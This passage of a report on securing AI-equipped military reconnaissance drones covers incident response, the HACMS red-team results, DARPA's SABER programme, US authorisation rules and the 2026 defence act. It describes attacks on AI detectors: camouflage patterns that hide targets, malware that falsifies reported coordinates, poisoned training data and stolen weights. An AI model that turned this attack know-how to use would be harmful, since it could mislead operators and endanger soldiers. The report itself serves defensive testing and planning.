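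In November 2026 the German military grounded its fleet of Quantum Systems drones after a reported cyberattack on the manufacturer (Paganini, 2026, *German Military Grounds Quantum Systems Drones Following Reported Cyberattack*). The company confirmed that an attack had disrupted its operations. *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the intruders planted malware in updates for Qbase, software that Ukraine and the German armed forces use. The company said the attack had failed and that there was "no risk".

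Even if the company was right, grounding the drones was defensible because the buyer could not yet confirm the company's claim. But it took healthy drones out of service along with any infected ones. A unit that records which software version each drone and ground station runs can take out of service only those that installed the suspect update.

Stopping a drone where it is can be the worst response to a suspected compromise. *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a US underwater drone had stopped working before Iran seized it near the Strait of Hormuz in September 2026. A security rule that makes a drone land immediately could likewise let the enemy capture it. If a reconnaissance drone fails a security check while being jammed, it should stop reporting detections and follow its usual default of recording and flying home. A strike drone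 should also lose its permission to attack.

### Fallbacks that work without the AI

Switching off a suspect detector is safe only if something else can do its job. Where AI controls physical equipment, the Canadian Centre recommends independent safeguards such as emergency stops and spring-return valves, which move to a safe position when power fails.

The example drone's operator can fall back on the raw video while the link is up. Without a link, the flight controller can bring the drone home using its compass and motion sensors. The flight controller should run on its own computer, or at least in strictly separated software of the kind tested in the US programme HACMS.

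A fallback can fail if it has a hidden dependency on the system being switched off. If the drone's optical navigation software runs on the same computer as the detector, switching that computer off also removes the drone's best way of getting home when satellite navigation is jammed. The only convincing test is to fly with the AI computer off and satellite navigation unavailable. Operators also need practice working without the detector, because someone who has relied on detection boxes for months may be slow to spot a truck without them.

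### Bringing a drone back into service

Guidance differs on whether to preserve evidence or contain the incident first. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026), which covers language-model systems, recommends making forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before containment. Microsoft puts containment before investigation. If a drone is on the ground, the unit can cut its radio link but leave the power on, which stops the malware from reaching other systems and keeps the memory intact for copying. If the drone is still flying and sending false coordinates, stopping those reports comes before copying the memory.

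The full sequence for one compromised drone would be:

1. Preserve the evidence. Copy the memory first, while the power is still on, and then the storage. Record who handled each copy.
2. Revoke the drone's credentials, along with any others that the malware could have read.
3. Search the rest of the fleet. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) warns that if investigators check only the known target, the attack may continue unnoticed elsewhere.
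4. Reinstall everything from trusted media, including the firmware. Check the media first, and clean the maintenance laptops before they touch a drone, or they may infect it again.
5. Issue new keys. This has to come after the reinstallation, because malware still on the drone could copy them.
6. Check the data that the drone returned. Quarantine every frame it sent since the last time trusted evidence showed that it was sound.
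7. Decide whether to retrain the detector.
8. Return the drone to service under closer monitoring, starting with flights where a mistake would do little harm.

If the attack reached all 200 drones and each reinstallation took 45 minutes, reinstalling them all from ten clean laptops would take 15 hours. Reinstalling may not be enough against a very capable attacker. NIST says that an owner who doesn't know all of the attacker's methods may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system. For a cheap drone, replacing the computer may also cost less than investigating it.

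Whether to retrain depends on when the suspect frames arrived. Say the drone last passed a trusted check on 1 June, the unit trained a new detector on 10 June, and it discovered the malware on 20 June. If the training set included any of the drone's frames from after 1 June, the unit should go back to the previous model, reissued under a new version number, and retrain without those frames. Even a few suspect frames are reason enough to do this, because an attacker would choose them for their effect. If the frames arrived after the training, deleting them is enough. The bill of materials for each release should show which frames went into it.

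An organisation will probably have to decide how to contain a compromise before it knows everything that happened. At one supercomputing centre, staff detected about two thirds of attacks on the day they happened, but investigations took 53 days on average.

### What revocation cannot undo

Revoking a key stops the enemy from using it on equipment that has received the revocation, but the enemy keeps any information already obtained. Footage from the drone may have shown where the unit launches its drones and where its soldiers sleep, so the unit may have to move. The enemy also keeps any model weights it has copied, so the unit should deploy its next detector earlier than planned.

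Revocation also does not correct reports that people have already believed. Someone has to trace every target the drone reported since 1 June, tell the units that received those reports, and check each target against other sources. If the artillery has already fired on false coordinates, this work can only correct the record.

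## Testing by attack and deciding whether to field the system

Before the unit sends 200 drones into combat, it needs to know whether their defences can withstand an attack. A technician with a checklist can confirm that a drone refuses an unsigned bootloader, but attackers look for routes the checklist doesn't cover. Owners therefore use a red team, a group authorised to attack the system as an enemy would and report how far it got.

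### What a test has to state

"The red team couldn't break in" means very little on its own. Two people with a weekend and no documents might fail against a drone that a better-prepared team could take over in an afternoon. The unit should write down the conditions before the test starts, because afterwards the manufacturer will be tempted to call any successful attack unrealistic. For the example fleet, they could look like this:

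| Condition | What the unit writes down |
|---|---|
| Starting access | One switched-off drone, as an enemy might find it after a crash, and no passwords |
| Knowledge | All design documents and source code, but no private keys |
| Time and people | Four testers for six weeks |
| Tools | An ordinary electronics workshop, without equipment for opening chips |
| Rules | No attacks on drones flying real missions, and a safety pilot who can take control at any time |
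| Effects sought | Read the model's weights, or make a second drone load an altered model |
| Defenders | Operators know that a test is coming but not when |

Giving the testers the source code saves them weeks of work that a hostile intelligence service would have the resources to do. The unit can also run a second test in which the testers start with root access to the AI computer of a drone in flight. This test shows how much damage malware can do once it is on board, but not how hard it is to get it there.

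Failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones. Suppose the testers paint a camouflage pattern on a launcher and fly a drone over it 42 times, and the drone detects the launcher every time. If the pattern has the same chance p of working on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of 42 failures is (1 − p)^42. That falls to 5 percent when p is 6.9 percent, so the testers can be fairly confident that the pattern works on fewer than 7 percent of flights. If they had instead tried six patterns on seven flights each, and all had failed, the limit for each pattern would be 35 percent.

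Flights on the same afternoon share the same light and weather, so the real uncertainty is larger. The result also covers only the patterns the testers tried, but an enemy with a copy of the weights can try thousands.

### HACMS and the hacked quadcopter

One unusually well-described test comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains how researchers tried to protect vehicles from remote attack by proving mathematically that parts of the vehicles' software were free of certain faults. Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA, so this is partly the sponsor's account, but it clearly states what access the testers had.

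The aircraft researchers worked on an open-source quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two optional pilots. The programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly and that attackers knew everything about the design, including the source code, but couldn't touch the vehicle. It concentrated on remote attacks because they can hit many vehicles at once.

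The red team first spent six weeks testing the unmodified vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then took control of the aircraft.

Over the next 16 months, the researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in a language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the new software was free of such errors and would discard any message that was malformed or came from an unauthenticated sender. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the aircraft, although jamming could still stop messages from arriving. The red team got another six weeks with the source code and couldn't break in by radio. A DARPA testing expert said the quadcopter was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

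The second round is more relevant to a drone with AI on board. The researchers gave the quadcopter two computers, one to keep it stable and one to handle communications and flight plans. The second computer ran seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can reach. Earlier proofs had shown that seL4's code meets its specification and that it can stop programs in separate partitions from interfering with one another. One partition held the verified code, including everything that communicated with the ground station. The other held Linux and a vision application, both unverified, with access to the camera and Wi-Fi hardware.

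This time the testers also received root access to the Linux partition, the same access that malware has on the example drone. After six weeks they had not escaped from the partition or disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed its vision application, but every function it needed to fly kept working. The Little Bird had a similar arrangement, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

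In the last phase, the researchers added a verified geofence, a program that overrides other software to keep the Little Bird inside a permitted area. They then simulated a dishonest maintainer who loaded malware and a supplier who delivered an infected camera. Neither attack could make the aircraft leave the area.

### What the proofs left out

The proofs covered the seL4 microkernel, the quadcopter's flight and communication code, the geofence and the software that decides whether the Little Bird is on the ground, but no learned model. The researchers proved that seL4 and the geofence fully matched their specifications, but for the first version of the quadcopter's code they proved only that certain kinds of fault were absent.

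A similar proof for a vehicle detector would be hard even to state. A compiler's specification is fairly short because it only has to require that the translated program behaves like the original. Nobody has an equally exact description of what a truck looks like from 300 metres in rain. The detector could therefore miss trucks even if engineers had proved that its arithmetic was correct.

Proofs also depend on their assumptions. Fisher and colleagues give the example of CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. Researchers testing compilers with random programs still found bugs in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover and in its description of the hardware. For the example drone, the weak assumption is the one about hardware. HACMS excluded physical attacks, so its results don't show whether a system would resist an enemy who glitches the chip on a workbench.

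The work was also slow. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 480,000. The team needed two person-years to design and write the code and another eleven to prove it correct. Those figures are about a decade old, and better tools have probably reduced the effort. But the CUDA and TensorRT software on a Jetson is far larger than a microkernel. Fisher and colleagues advise developers to verify only the code that the whole system's security depends on.

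For the unit, this means buying a drone whose flight software is isolated from its AI computer, then repeating the second HACMS test on it. A drone that passes should be able to fly home with malware on board, but it could still send false coordinates throughout the flight, because the HACMS attack succeeded completely against the vision application.

### What testers found in ordinary weapon systems

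HACMS had specialists and several years to improve its vehicles, so GAO's 2018 audit of US weapon systems is a better guide to ordinary programmes at the time. Between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found flaws that could endanger the mission in nearly all the systems under development. One two-person team gained access to a system in an hour and full control within a day, and another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. The officials responsible had believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the results as unrealistic.

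Testers could exploit many of the flaws without advanced techniques, and finding them didn't ensure that anyone would fix them. One programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws identified in an earlier assessment. In a follow-up audit in March 2021, GAO found better testing and more access to experts, but three of the five contracts it examined had no cybersecurity requirements when the government signed them. A manufacturer whose contract lacks such requirements can reasonably charge extra to fix security flaws.

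These older findings do not measure today's systems, but they suggest two clauses for the unit's contract with its drone manufacturer. One would give a red team access, and the other would require the manufacturer to fix the flaws the team finds and pay for a retest.

### SABER: attacking AI under battlefield conditions

The 2018 audit didn't focus on AI, but in 2025 DARPA started a programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to build a red team that does. DARPA's *SABER* page says that most attacks on AI have taken place in simulations or under controlled physical conditions. Nobody had demonstrated them in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

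Because of that uncertainty, tests can overestimate or underestimate the danger of an attack. A pattern that fools a detector in a car park may fail against a moving drone in smoke, but several weak attacks may work well together. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), programme manager Nathaniel Bastian said that researchers had not fully explored combined attacks. An enemy might jam the example drone's link so that the operator can't see the raw video, then use a camouflage pattern that the operator would have noticed. A test of the pattern alone would underestimate the danger.

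SABER therefore combines physical objects such as printed patches with attacks on the AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, which includes jamming. The targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could field within one to three years. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) gives the rules in more detail:

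- Each exercise lasts at least seven days.
- The testers work with different levels of access, from "white-box" to "hidden-box". White-box testers usually know how the whole system works, while hidden-box testers get the least information.
- Any route in is allowed, but only effects on the AI parts of the system count. Cyberattacks on the other side's command posts are out of scope.
- The testers have to consider several sensors on the same vehicle, such as ordinary and thermal cameras.
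- They will try poisoning training data, with no guarantee that the defenders use the poisoned data.
- The score depends on how far the attack degrades both the system and the decisions of the person supervising it.

The last rule is worth copying because an attack's success depends on the operator as well as the detector. A patch that hides a launcher from the detector has failed in practice if the operator spots the launcher on the raw video. An attack can also succeed while the detector's output is still correct, if it makes the operator stop trusting the detector.

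The programme looks for weaknesses and doesn't develop defences, but the testers will share what they learn with the defenders. It concentrates on small models like the example detector rather than language models.

SABER has four stages over 24 months, starting with an exercise to measure the red team's baseline. Proposals were due on 6 May 2025, so the programme will run until at least May 2027. DARPA's page lists no results. Most of the work is classified, and participants need DARPA's approval to publish, so the public may never see the most useful findings. The unit can apply the published rules to its own drones now rather than wait for those findings.

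### From test results to permission to operate

In the US military, an authorising official decides whether a system may operate and accepts the risk that remains. The tailoring guide from DoD explains how an AI model fits into that decision. The hardware and software that host the model need an authorisation to operate. The model doesn't get one of its own, but the official has to see evidence about it. For a detector on a drone, the process would run roughly as follows:

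1. The development team assesses the model and collects the evidence. This includes where the model came from, how the team trained it, and the results of scans and security tests.
2. The team adds the evidence to the drone's authorisation package. If the drone has no package of its own, the evidence goes into the package of the larger system that covers it.
3. A security assessor reviews the package.
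4. The official approves the system, refuses it, or approves it with conditions. For serious flaws that nobody can fix in time, the official has to justify the decision in a written plan that tracks the repairs.
5. The team monitors the system and reviews its security controls at least once a year.

The guide calls itself "tailoring guidance and best practices". The policies it cites are binding, but each part of the department can choose how to meet them and how much risk to tolerate. The guide says there is "currently no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is enough. Two officials could therefore reach different decisions from the same red-team report without either breaking a rule.

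Some flexibility in testing makes sense, because a detector that sorts photographs in an office needs less protection than one that directs artillery. But flexibility also lets a team under time pressure choose the tests it expects to pass. The unit can prevent this by agreeing the pass marks with the official before the red team starts.

Authorising officials are also not responsible for how well the model performs, although the guide tells them to consider its performance. A detector that misses a third of launchers could have an excellent security package, so the unit needs somebody else to decide whether the detector is good enough to use.

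Frequent retraining can also make test results out of date. The guide says that adding a model to an approved system usually won't require a new authorisation unless it changes the risk. That suits a unit that replaces its detector every month, but by February there may be no drone still running the detector that the red team tested in January. A full test every month would be too expensive. The unit could instead save the attacks that worked in the full test, repeat them against every new detector, and bring the red team back once a year or whenever the hardware or update process changes.

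### What the US defence act for 2026 requires

Congress asked for firmer rules on the security of military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a policy for the whole Defense Department, and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a framework that contractors will eventually have to follow.

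| | Section 1512 | Section 1513 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats named | Malicious code in model files, tampering, data leaks, prompt injection, copying of models, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks | Insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering, and theft or exposure of models and data |
| Other contents | Standards for testing, auditing and monitoring; staff training | Physical security, continuous monitoring and incident reporting |
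| Deadlines | Policy by 16 June 2026; report to Congress by 31 August 2026 | Progress update by 16 June 2026; no date for the framework itself |
| Effect on contractors | None directly | New purchasing rules, fitted to the work each contractor does |

Section 1512's list suits chatbots better than drones. It includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to break its rules and so don't apply to a vehicle detector, but it doesn't mention patterns that deceive a camera. The list isn't exhaustive, so the policy could still cover such patterns.

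Section 1513 covers more of what a drone manufacturer handles, including source code, weights, training data and testing software. The framework must prioritise the most capable AI systems and call for protecting them at a level close to that of classified national security systems. A small detector may therefore fall under lighter rules. But the law also requires protection in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering could cause, and tampering with a detector that directs artillery could kill people.

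Neither the policy nor the report was easy to find in public by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the report goes to two congressional committees and the law doesn't require the department to publish either document. A contractor who needs to know the current rules should ask the contracting officer.

Other sections of the act may matter as much in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1533 creates a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, including testing procedures and security requirements. This could supply the common criteria that the tailoring guide lacks. Section 1507 stops the department from closing certain red teams unless it first gives Congress a specified certification. Keeping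 these teams matters because, without enough testers, stricter testing rules would mostly cause delays.

### The suspended checks on contractors

Section 1513 requires the department to build on its existing security schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). CMMC checks whether contractors protect sensitive government information on their own networks. In Phase I, companies assess themselves. Phase II would have brought in independent assessors from 10 November 2026.

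On 13 July 2026 the department suspended Phase II (Department of War, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, 2026). Department of War is a secondary name that the Department of Defense adopted in September 2025. Self-assessments stay in force, the government will assess some companies itself, and contracts still require contractors to protect the information. The department also set up a task force to review the whole scheme within 60 days.

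The department justified the pause on grounds of cost, arguing that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work and would delay equipment that soldiers need. Industry sent more than 1,100 responses, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses are a useful measure of how unpopular the scheme was, but many came from companies that would have had to pay for it. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also criticised CMMC for assessing companies at a single moment, which is a fair objection to any certificate that lasts for years.

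The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, replied that nothing can substitute for a third-party check. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the 2018 audit supports part of its argument, because the officials who believed their weapons were secure were in effect assessing themselves.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that Davies promised to publish the task force's findings. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

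The certificate would have shown a drone buyer that an assessor had approved the manufacturer's office network, but not whether the drones leave the factory with the SecurityMode fuse burned. The network's security still matters to the buyer because the network may hold the source code and the build server. While Phase II is suspended, the unit can use the contract to require its own check, such as an independent test of the build server before the first delivery.

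### Fielding now or testing longer

The case for fielding systems quickly is strongest in war. A drone can't protect anyone while it is still being tested, and an enemy who changes camouflage every few weeks can make a detector obsolete before it reaches the field. Slow approval also delays security fixes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes a Pentagon strategy from January that prioritises speed and calls for a wartime footing. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the benefit of stricter security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

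On the other hand, a flaw in one drone is usually present in all 200, and the unit may discover it during a battle. Repairs are also harder once the drones are scattered along a front. According to the department's own guidance, trustworthiness speeds up adoption because soldiers hesitate to use systems they don't trust. But GAO found that the office responsible for that work had problems with staffing and with coordination across the department.

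A rough calculation shows how the decision to test first depends on the chance of a flaw. Suppose the drones have a 20 percent chance of a flaw affecting the whole fleet, and a six-week test would find it 70 percent of the time. If such a flaw did as much harm as losing the fleet for a year, the test would save an average of 0.2 × 0.7 × 52, or about 7.3 weeks of fleet use, for a delay of six weeks, so testing first is slightly better. If the chance of a flaw is only 10 percent, the saving falls to 3.6 weeks and the unit should field the drones at once. People who disagree about testing often disagree about the chance of a flaw, which nobody knows for a new system.

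The unit could field part of the fleet, sending one ground station's 25 drones to the front while the red team tests a few of the others. The soldiers would get some reconnaissance immediately, and if the red team found a serious flaw, the unit would have to recall 25 drones instead of 200. Those 25 should carry an older AI model in case the enemy captures a drone.

When the results arrive, the decision should depend on how far the damage spreads and whether the unit can limit it. For the example fleet, reasonable decisions might be:

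| What the red team reports | Decision |
|---|---|
| One captured drone let the testers command others | Don't field any more drones, and recall those at the front |
| The testers read the weights from a captured drone after five weeks | Field the drones and replace the detector every month |
| A roof pattern hid a launcher on one flight in ten | Field them for reconnaissance, with an operator watching the raw video, but not for autonomous strikes |
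| Malware on the AI computer falsified reports but couldn't affect the flight | Field them only if the ground station checks positions against the raw frames and flight data |
| The testers ran out of time before they reached the update server | Treat the server as untested and keep it disconnected until they finish |

A summary for a busy commander may list an untested update server under "no flaws found", so the red team should report what it didn't test as prominently as the flaws it found.

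Conditions also tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, or to be forgotten when the staff change. An approval for reconnaissance only should name the person who enforces that limit and the date the approval expires. If the manufacturer hasn't fixed the flaw by then, the official has to review the evidence and sign again. The House Armed Services Committee's proposals for fiscal 2027 included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for deploying models rapidly. Reports from other units would help with the second decision, since a flaw that looked theoretical in the first test may have been used against someone else's drones by then.
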